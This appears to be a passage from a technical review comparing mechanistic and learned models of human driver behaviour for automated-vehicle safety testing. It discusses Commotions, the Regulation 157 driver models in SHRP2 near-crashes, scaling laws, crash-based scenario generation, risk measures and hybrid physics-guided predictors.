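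Commotions had a different disadvantage, since it received only distances along a line while Trajectron++ received full positions on the road. To test the effect of this difference, Schumann and colleagues ran logistic regression with each kind of input. On random splits, full positions gave significantly better results in three of 11 comparisons and worse in none. On the critical split, they gave better results in two and worse in one. The poorer inputs may therefore explain some of Commotions' losses on random splits, but they are a weak explanation for its losses in unusual cases. Schumann and colleagues say it is not yet settled which of the two models is better.

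The researchers tried 16 versions of Commotions, then picked one for displacement error and another for the remaining measures. They chose these using results on the same test sets that they later used to compare Commotions with rival models, which gave Commotions an advantage. In both chosen versions, the car with right of way keeps its speed. Versions in which both drivers react to each other did no better overall, so the comparison provides little evidence about the model's account of how drivers negotiate.

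The critical split has a more basic problem, because it selects cases by the outcome that the models have to predict. Suppose one driver in 20 takes a two-second gap. The best forecast is a 5% chance of going, but it looks wrong because the critical test set includes only the driver who went, while the other 19 stay in the training data. A model that relies heavily on gap size, as logistic regression probably does, will do especially badly. The test set also includes large gaps that drivers rejected, which are not dangerous, since those drivers merely waited longer than they needed to. The split therefore tests predictions of surprising decisions, only some of which are risky, and none of the drivers had to respond to a sudden hazard.

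### Newer comparisons

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark into a general platform with 12 datasets and an option to hold out the most safety-critical cases. The platform could support a much better test of mechanistic models, but the published experiments compare only four learned models.

Those experiments do show how easily results from one split can mislead. When the researchers divided the Argoverse 2 data into nine parts and tested on each in turn, the predictor FJMP was sometimes better than Wayformer and sometimes worse. On the standard test set alone, FJMP looked better at predicting several road users jointly. The Commotions study used a single critical split, so its results could mislead in the same way.

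The STEP experiments also suggest that learned models can predict a driver's decision better than their displacement errors imply. The researchers trained the four models on Argoverse 2, recorded mostly in the United States, and tested them on German roundabouts. Their minADE was 3.1 to 5.8 m, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 m for versions trained on the roundabouts. But their AUC for predicting who would go first was 0.97 to 0.98, almost as high as the 0.97 to 0.99 for the roundabout-trained versions. The test cases were chosen randomly, so the result doesn't extend to the most surprising decisions.

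Simple rules have beaten learned predictors on unfamiliar data in at least two other studies. *CAMNet* (2025) took predictors trained on Argoverse 2 and tested them on positions that vehicles had broadcast by radio. Without retraining, the predictors did worse than the rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, although the study's own network beat the rule after further training on the new data. In *TrajEvo* (2025), a language model evolved short prediction rules using one set of pedestrian recordings. On another set, these rules were more accurate than the neural networks tested.

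These studies show that a model with few assumptions can work better on new data than a large network. They don't directly support cognitive theory, because none of these rules describes how people perceive or decide. The constant-velocity rule would be useless in a conflict, since it predicts that nobody will brake.

Which kind of model is better may also depend on its use. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, fitted rule-based and learned driver models to German motorway recordings, then used them as the surrounding traffic to train a simulated automated vehicle. In a similar experiment, they trained a robot to take objects from people. The models that most resembled human data did not consistently produce the best-performing vehicle or robot. Developers therefore can't choose a model for training on realism alone, although a model used as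 a safety benchmark has to match human behaviour.

### Regulation 157's driver models in real near-crashes

The two driver models in Regulation 157 are mechanistic in a loose sense. They specify when drivers notice a danger, how long they take to react and how hard they brake, but include neither looming nor evidence accumulation. An earlier study had tested the models only on everyday motorway traffic, so they had the same gap in their testing as many learned models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested them on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, the large American study that filmed drivers. In each, a slower car had cut in from the next lane.

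In the Japanese "competent and careful" model, the simulated driver ignores a car in the next lane until that car has moved more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to react. It then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision (TTC) is below two seconds.

The Fuzzy Safety Model instead predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet. It rates the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent collision.

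Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each near-crash from video and radar. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| Response compared with the human driver | Competent and careful | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
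| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The competent and careful model thus crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, or 13% (95% interval about 3% to 32%). The human drivers avoided a crash every time, but only because the researchers had selected near-crashes. A model exactly as skilled as those drivers might still crash occasionally through bad luck. This selection probably explains little of the difference, since the sample came from 685 events, of which only three were crashes.

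The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the person did. In one of them, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

### Why the models mistimed their braking

Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models lack a measure of urgency. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, but the competent and careful model has the same delay for a slow drift as for a sudden swerve.

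For example, suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in a lane 3.5 m wide. When the model first detects the car moving over, the car's side is 0.475 m from the lane marking. The model can brake 1.15 seconds later. By then, the car is only 0.1 m over the marking if it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, but 1.25 m over if it moves at 1.5 m/s.

The model fails when the other car arrives so quickly that the gap is much shorter by the time the model's fixed delay is over. Weak braking doesn't seem to be the problem, because at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a TTC of two seconds leaves 20 m, and the model needs only about 9.5 m to remove that speed.

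The half-second difference may partly come from how Olleja and colleagues measured the human response. They counted it from when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which can happen when a driver just lifts off the accelerator. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) gives 0.4 m/s² for lifting off the accelerator in the competent and careful model. Some drivers may therefore have started to brake slightly after the recorded response, though this wouldn't affect the three crashes.

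The choice of drivers could bias the comparison in either direction. SHRP2's near-crashes probably leave out drivers who slowed early and gently, and two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35. But the researchers also excluded near-crashes involving distraction. In a preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) judge that the sample is closer to average drivers, or even to less safe ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than these drivers did, which makes the model that brakes late look worse and the one that brakes early look more reasonable.

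Early braking can still distort a safety test. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its own lane and cuts in sharply two seconds later. The Fuzzy Safety Model may brake in response to the harmless drift and so avoid a crash that even a careful driver could not. The test would then count the crash as preventable and hold an automated vehicle to a stricter standard than the regulation intends.

Olleja and colleagues suggest improving the models by adding the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the lane. They also mention Waymo's method of timing responses from the first surprising evidence. They did not test any of these changes on the 38 near-crashes. Their case for urgency relies partly on findings from rear-end conflicts, and they think it is reasonable to extend those findings to cut-ins.

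### General weaknesses and the replies to them

Most mechanistic models cover only a narrow range of situations. Commotions has to work through every combination of the road users' plans, and with two plans each, two drivers give four combinations and ten give 1,024. Schumann and colleagues accept that their model will always be limited to situations with few possible behaviours. The Regulation 157 models simulate braking but not steering, so the validation study had to leave out near-crashes in which the driver swerved.

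Supporters of mechanistic models can cite the active inference model, which handled three kinds of conflict by sampling plans instead of listing them all. However, each conflict involved only one other vehicle.

Commotions is also difficult to fit. Parts of it have no usable gradient, so the researchers had to use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results from earlier sets of parameters to choose the next set to try. The 10,000-fold increase in speed shows that much of the original computing time was due to how the program was written. Schumann and colleagues still call the training cumbersome, and it would probably become harder with more parameters.

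Researchers often set parameters by hand instead, and their choices can differ widely. The competent and careful model in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to perceive and react. A simpler model in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, based on another paragraph of the regulation, reacts in 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 8 m during the extra 0.8 seconds. The regulation doesn't give reasons for the competent and careful model's values, although the Japanese manufacturers' association has published some background.

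Explicit parameters let outsiders find out what went wrong. Olleja and colleagues traced three crashes to a fixed delay and a trigger based only on position, and could say what to change. Doing the same with a network of several million weights would be much harder.

The most serious weakness of mechanistic models is that their theory may be wrong outside the data that shaped it. Commotions assumes that drivers consider only futures in which nobody collides. This may describe ordinary negotiation well, but it means that a collision in the model can come only from a misjudged position or an unexpected move by the other driver. Similarly, a fixed reaction time may work in ordinary motorway traffic but fail in a sudden cut-in. Like learned models, mechanistic models have to extrapolate, and they will do so badly if they leave out something that matters in an emergency.

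The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* argues more broadly for cognitive models, on the grounds that purely learned models cannot predict the inattention, misjudgement and overload behind most crashes. With cognitive models, researchers can make simulated drivers differ by varying reaction time, risk tolerance or attention, whereas learned models usually vary behaviour by drawing random values with no psychological meaning. The review also argues that theory offers a basis for predicting how people will behave around automated vehicles, in situations missing from older recordings.

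The claim about inattention has some support from the braking models that Svärd and colleagues fitted to SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes, which included glances away from the road. The comparisons with Commotions and the Regulation 157 models don't test it, because neither includes distraction. The argument about automated vehicles is plausible, since old data can't show how people respond to something new. But a cognitive model would also need testing on encounters with automated vehicles, and Commotions showed no sign of extrapolating better than Trajectron++ on the critical split.

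## More data, crash data and hybrid models: can the gap be closed?

Supporters of learned models propose to make up for the shortage of dangerous examples by recording far more traffic, training on real crashes, generating dangerous scenes by computer or building some theory into the network. Some of these remedies add observations of people in emergencies, while others only make better use of ordinary recordings, which helps to the extent that people behave in emergencies as they do in routine traffic.

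### More data and larger models

Waymo has measured how much a predictor improves with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 versions of a predictor that closely follows MotionLM, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. They used 541 million training examples from 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving, whereas the public Waymo dataset covers 574 hours. In each example, the model receives five seconds of movement and forecasts the next 11 seconds for eight road users.

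The researchers tried different combinations of model size and data at seven levels of computing effort. The lowest penalty they could reach, $L$, fell steadily as the amount of computing, $C$, increased:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving the penalty $L_\infty$. Researchers call this kind of regular relation a scaling law. The best use of ten times as much computing is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

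Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that $L_\infty$ comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and the simple scene descriptions given to the model. If it instead reflects how unpredictable people are, no amount of data will remove it.

The larger models also drove better. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained them to drive a simulated automated vehicle, then tested them in 30-second scenes chosen for interest and variety. A run failed if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose, which partly addresses the worry that better forecasts don't lead to better driving. But the count mixes collisions with slow or hasty driving, so collisions may have fallen more slowly than the total. Some of the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings and the rest were learned agents, so the test can't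 show how the vehicle would cope with real people in an emergency.

The scaling law describes average performance. Baniodeh and colleagues give separate curves for the recording vehicle, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but none for risky scenes. At the rates found in the 100-Car study, the recording vehicles would have had roughly 2,000 near-crashes based on miles driven, or 8,000 based on hours. Each could appear in about nine overlapping examples, so between one in 28,000 and one in 8,000 examples would include a near-crash. The true share could be lower because Waymo's safety drivers were at the wheel, or higher because the examples also include surrounding traffic.

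Near-crashes are so small a share of the data that the average error curve fits two very different possibilities. The pessimistic one is that a network learns about near-crashes only from other near-crashes, at the same rate as it learns about routine driving from routine driving. After 541 million examples, its error in near-crashes would then be what its error in routine traffic was after some tens of thousands. The optimistic one is that the network learns most of what it needs from routine driving, so both errors fall together. Waymo could find out which is closer to the truth by plotting the curve for its riskiest scenes alone.

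Some evidence suggests that the mix of scenes matters as well as the amount of data. Baniodeh and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who used 30,000 hours of driving data and found significant gains from increasing the share of unusual scenes.

Driving more miles adds real observations of emergencies, but slowly. At one near-crash per 2,600 miles, a fleet would have to drive 260 million miles to record 100,000 of its own. It could collect more by also recording near-crashes between other road users. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the surrounding traffic, the models could still predict the recording vehicle's path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the vehicle's own. However, all the observations came from the same vehicles' sensors, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

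### What a fleet's safety record can show

A low crash rate in a driverless fleet is evidence that the vehicles are safe, but much weaker evidence that their software predicts people accurately in emergencies, because a vehicle can make up for poor predictions by driving cautiously and reacting quickly.

Suppose an automated car is passing a side road at 10 m/s and a driver there might pull out. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 m to stop. If it slows to 5 m/s beforehand, it needs only about 1.6 m. With that margin, the car may avoid a collision whether its software gave the other driver a 1% or a 10% chance of pulling out, and its collision record would then be the same in both cases.

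Caution also leaves fewer emergencies in which to check the predictions. Liu and Feng describe this as a paradox in which a vehicle meets fewer dangerous situations as it becomes safer, and so can learn less about them.

Even the claim that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes a long time to establish for deaths. The American rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. That record would still not validate a model of human drivers. For that, the developer would have to compare the forecasts made during the fleet's near-crashes with what people did. The record is even less relevant to simulated traffic, where the model has to reproduce the mistakes of people who drive into others.

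### Training on critical moments and on crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to challenge an automated one, using only the rare part of the data. They removed the moments in which nothing critical was happening, so the remaining examples were much more informative. The rarity theorem fits this kind of task best.

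A test that makes danger more common must then correct for having done so. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and simulated drivers do so in one of every ten. Each resulting crash should then count as

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{0.00001}{0.1} = 0.0001$$

of a crash, where $p$ is the real frequency and $q$ the simulated one. The correction depends on $p$, which has to come from recordings of people. If the true frequency is one in 10,000, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, no matter how many critical moments the simulation contains. Training on critical moments makes testing much faster, but it adds no information about what people do in them.

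Recordings of real crashes do add such information. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) used the speed, turning and radar signals from SHRP2 to reconstruct the paths of the vehicles in 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They describe this as the largest set of its kind. However, the radar faced only forwards. They removed events that involved something behind the car or a shapeless obstacle such as a kerb, and events with too little data, which left 282 crashes and 4,593 near-crashes.

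*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* uses these reconstructions to simulate crashes in other places. Its system, CrashSim, starts with an ordinary nuScenes scene. A vision-language model, which can process images and text, uses a top-down view of the scene to pick a vehicle that might plausibly come into conflict with the automated car. CrashSim then finds the most similar event in its library of real crashes and near-crashes. It copies how the vehicle in that event changed speed and direction over six seconds, and when the danger became apparent and the emergency response began. Finally, it steers a traffic generator trained on nuScenes towards that pattern.

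The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence of events in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when the researchers removed its library of real examples. The library therefore closed half of the gap between simulated and real crashes. In crashes from two earlier generators, vehicles mostly accelerated into the collision, with hardly any emergency response.

This comparison is partly circular. The real crashes came from the same SHRP2 reconstructions as the library, and the paper does not mention holding any back for the test. CrashSim also penalises the generator for departing from the timing of the library event, so some agreement in timing is built in. A stricter test would remove some crashes from the library and check whether the system could reproduce how the drivers in them responded.

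CrashSim's scenes are still useful for testing planners because they show larger differences between them. Among five planners, the gap between the best and worst normalised scores was 0.08 on nuScenes and 0.58 on the generated scenes. But copying a driver's recorded response does not predict how that driver would respond in a different situation. If a real driver braked with 15 m to spare, for example, the recording does not show what that driver would have done with 10 m. The paper lists more responsive surrounding traffic as future work.

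Some papers with "crash data" in their titles use no recorded crashes. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to transfer risky behaviour from human crashes to simulated traffic. For their motorway test, they created crashes by pairing a lane-changing car from the highD drone recordings with a car that had been nearby at a different time. For the intersection test, they ran a learned predictor until its vehicles collided. In each setting, they collected 7,000 dangerous states for each of three types of collision.

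One network learned to sort these states by the two vehicles' relative positions, headings and speeds. The system then adjusted the weights of an ordinary predictor in 30 small steps, until its forecast ended in a state like those in the chosen group. When the researchers aimed for left sideswipes on the motorway, 20% of runs ended in a collision of any kind, compared with 1.7% for a simpler method. Front impacts were harder to produce. They occurred in 0.6% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the simpler method.

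To check realism, Lu and colleagues compared the vehicles' final positions with those in their artificial crashes. A close match shows that the system can reproduce its training data, but not that people crash in this way. Each example is also a snapshot of two vehicles, so it doesn't show when a driver noticed the danger or began to brake. Lu and colleagues plan to use realistic accident data in future work.

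### Learning to recognise danger from normal driving

A model can learn to detect danger without any dangerous examples, if it learns what is normal. Jiao and colleagues trained a network on ordinary encounters to estimate how far apart road users usually stay at given speeds and directions of travel. Their risk measure depends on how unusual the present spacing is:

$$M = \log_{10}\!\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S > s \mid X)}\right]$$

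Here $s$ is the present spacing, $X$ describes the situation, and $\Pr(S > s \mid X)$ is the share of comparable encounters in which people keep a larger distance. If people keep a larger distance in half of these encounters, $M$ is zero. If they do so in 999 of 1,000, $M$ is 2.8, and in 9,999 of 10,000, it is 3.8. More information about the situation, such as whether there is rain or poor light, can change what counts as normal.

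Jiao and colleagues tested the measure on 2,481 near-crashes and 110 crashes from SHRP2. The version in their main comparison, trained only on lane changes on German motorways, scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means catching every dangerous event without false alarms. The best of four existing measures scored 0.84, and a two-dimensional version of time-to-collision scored 0.82. At its most accurate setting, the new measure gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. Two of the older measures gave 2.8 seconds but were less accurate.

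This is good evidence that routine data contain information about danger, and that this information also applies in another country and to other kinds of conflict. However, the selection of events probably makes all the methods look better than they are. SHRP2 does not record which nearby vehicle was the dangerous one, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by agreement among the methods under test. They kept only the 2,591 of 4,875 events in which enough methods agreed. Versions of the new measure also outnumbered the four older measures among these methods, which may have favoured the new one.

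A much larger share of alarms would be false on the road than in the test, which had only about 1.5 safe periods for every dangerous one. At a setting that caught 90% of the dangerous events, 19% of the alarms were false, which means about one safe period in seven set off an alarm. With one near-crash in 57 hours of driving, almost every alarm at that setting would be false.

Detecting an abnormal situation is also easier than predicting what someone will do in it. A detector only has to learn normal spacing, which ordinary recordings show in plenty of examples, whereas a behaviour model has to predict which of many possible responses a person will choose, and when. In the Leeds experiment with the oncoming car, a spacing measure would presumably have raised an alarm in all three versions, although most drivers avoided a collision in two of them and crashed in the third. A single risk score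 also can't indicate whether a driver will brake, steer left or steer right.

A risk measure could still help a planner decide when to rely less on its predictor. It needs only the present positions and speeds, so it can give a warning while there is still time to act, whereas a monitor that detects forecast errors can give one only after a forecast has gone wrong.

The study also shows that adding data can make a model worse. Adding crossings and turns at urban intersections to the training data improved detection of crossing and turning conflicts at first, but accuracy fell once these examples made up too much of the data. By contrast, adding motorway lane changes steadily improved detection of conflicts with vehicles alongside or merging.

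### Generated and counterfactual scenes

In their 2025 position paper, Li and colleagues argue that safety research should learn from crashes that could have happened but did not. They call this counterfactual safety learning. Their starting point is how little a few crashes reveal. If crashes occur with probability $p$ and researchers observe $n$ encounters, the relative error in the estimated probability is about

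$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

where $np$ is the expected number of crashes. With four crashes the error is about 50%, and it takes 100 crashes to bring it down to 10%. Li and colleagues propose adding scenes that ended safely but had a high estimated chance of a crash, such as a driver following too closely or reacting late.

They also criticise simulators for varying each hazard independently. Suppose that slippery roads, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of drives. If they are independent, all three coincide in one drive in a million. But if slippery roads and poor visibility always occur together because rain causes both, all three coincide in one drive in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A simulator that ignores this connection will produce the combination too rarely, even if it produces each hazard at the right rate.

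That is a better way to choose scenes, but the estimated chance of a crash has to come from a model. If the model assumes that drivers brake sooner than they do, it will rate a dangerous scene as safe and leave it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is missing: "We know how people drive, but not how they crash within seconds". Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test whether generated near-misses improve predictions of human behaviour.

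Driving world models are a newer source of such scenes. These networks generate what a car's camera would see next, given the car's planned path. Developers have presented them as a way to predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA, in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*

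In each case, another vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked ahead. The researchers recorded the event with the car on its original path. They then replayed the same event while the car accelerated, slowed down or stopped, and used this second recording as the correct answer. A third recording showed the new path without the event. The world model received 1.5 seconds of video and the new path, and generated the next second. A score of 1 means the generated video matched the correct answer, and 0 means it matched the recording without the event.

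The usual method gives the model only the video from before the car's path changes. Zhang and colleagues tried a second method, which uses the rest of the original recording. It estimates how far away each visible surface was, redraws the scene from the car's new position and has the world model fill in whatever the camera did not record. The table gives the average scores for two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld.

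| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista, with full recording | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld, with full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle leaves side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the usual method, the generated videos mostly looked more like the recording without the event. The models were tested on a particular event without being given evidence that it happened, so this result doesn't show that they misunderstand drivers. In the side-street cases, the other vehicle appeared only after the supplied video had ended, so even a perfect predictor could not have known about it.

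Zhang and colleagues fix this by adding evidence about the event, but that evidence doesn't cover how people respond. In their test, the other vehicles followed fixed scripts and did not react when the car's path changed. The researchers consider this reasonable over such a short period because drivers need about a second to react. But a model that simulates a near-crash also has to cover the seconds after that, when the other driver brakes or swerves in response.

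Generated scenes may also contain movements that no vehicle could make. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) proposes checks for this and applies them to a generator trained on about 44,600 German motorway manoeuvres. One check limits the grip a manoeuvre requires, its sideways acceleration (3 m/s²) and its sideways jerk (5 m/s³). Because real drivers sometimes exceed these limits, the check compares the share of generated paths that pass with the share of recorded paths that pass.

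That comparison works for routine manoeuvres but could penalise a model that generates emergencies well. A driver who swerves to avoid a child may well exceed 3 m/s², so a realistic set of emergencies should fail more often than ordinary traffic. But a generated driver who drives into a stationary queue at constant speed would stay within every limit.

Mammen and colleagues also tested what information the generator keeps in its compressed description of a manoeuvre. From this description, a simple linear formula explained at least 94% of the variation in starting and final speeds and sideways positions, but at most 11% of the variation in how long each phase of the manoeuvre lasted. A more flexible formula explained between 46% and 66% of the variation in duration. Because timing is harder to extract from the description, a tester may find it difficult to directly make a simulated driver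 react half a second later.

### Building physics and rules into the network

Hybrid models combine a neural network with equations or rules that should hold everywhere. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed to work in cities it was not trained on. The model uses a method for ignoring local details of the map, together with a simple model of how a car moves.

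The network first converts the road users' past movements and the nearest 384 pieces of the map into lists of numbers. It treats half of the numbers for the map as features that should hold in any city, such as the general layout of a junction, and the other half as local details. During training, it makes one forecast with the full description and another in which random noise replaces the local half. The total penalty is

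$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}(Y,\hat{Y}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}(\tilde{Y},\hat{Y}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(Y,\tilde{Y})$$

where $Y$ is the forecast from the full description, $\tilde{Y}$ the forecast with noise and $\hat{Y}$ the path the vehicle really took. The first two terms penalise errors in the forecasts. The third penalises differences between them, so the network learns to put anything it needs into the half that stays intact.

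The second part of the model drafts possible paths with the equations of a two-wheeled vehicle:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L} \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the position, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the direction of travel, $\delta$ the steering angle, $L$ the distance between the axles and $a$ the acceleration. Dots mean rates of change. The first two equations are fixed, while small networks learn the turning rate and acceleration from data. Six such networks give six draft paths. Attention layers, which weight each part of the scene by its relevance, then combine the drafts with the map and traffic to produce the final forecasts.

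Zong and colleagues trained one version of their model on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. They trained another on a tenth of the Waymo training scenes and tested it on nuPlan. They report that the model significantly outperformed competing predictors in both tests. This supports the claim that the design helps in new cities, where fixed physics and a general idea of road layout should be useful. Zong and colleagues did not test dangerous scenes separately.

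The equations in this model describe how a vehicle moves but don't predict what its driver will do. A car travelling at 10 m/s will cover 7 m in the next second if its driver brakes at 6 m/s², and 10 m if the driver does nothing, and both paths obey the equations. The small networks receive only the vehicle's own position, direction and speed, so the draft paths can't respond to a car ahead. Any response has to come from the attention layers, which learn it from ordinary traffic. A final learned step can also change the drafts, so the finished path isn't guaranteed to obey the equations.

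Other hybrids build in rules about driver behaviour. Zong and colleagues describe one that combines a neural network with the Intelligent Driver Model, and another that uses the same rules in its training penalty. These rules may make car-following more stable, but they don't cover surprise, limited attention or the choice between braking and swerving.

Another option is to switch between models. The Adaptive Prediction Ensemble (2024) uses a learned predictor but falls back on a simple rule, that every vehicle keeps its present velocity, when the network is likely to be unreliable. Zong and colleagues object that both forecasts may be poor on a bend unfamiliar to the network, since the rule predicts a straight line. The weakness is more serious in a near-crash, because the rule would leave out the braking that the planner needs to anticipate.

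Switching to a fallback model would be more useful if that model came from research on people in danger. One candidate is the braking model that Svärd and colleagues fitted to SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes. The network could continue to predict paths in ordinary traffic, and a risk measure like that of Jiao and colleagues could trigger the switch. The braking model would add information that routine recordings lack, but it covers only braking, so it could not predict a swerve.

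Adding theory to a learned model does not guarantee an improvement, either. Combining Commotions with Trajectron++ brought no clear advantage over Trajectron++ alone on the most surprising decisions. Any new hybrid would need testing on near-crashes not used to develop either of its parts. The SHRP2 reconstructions now make such a test possible for conflicts in front of the car.
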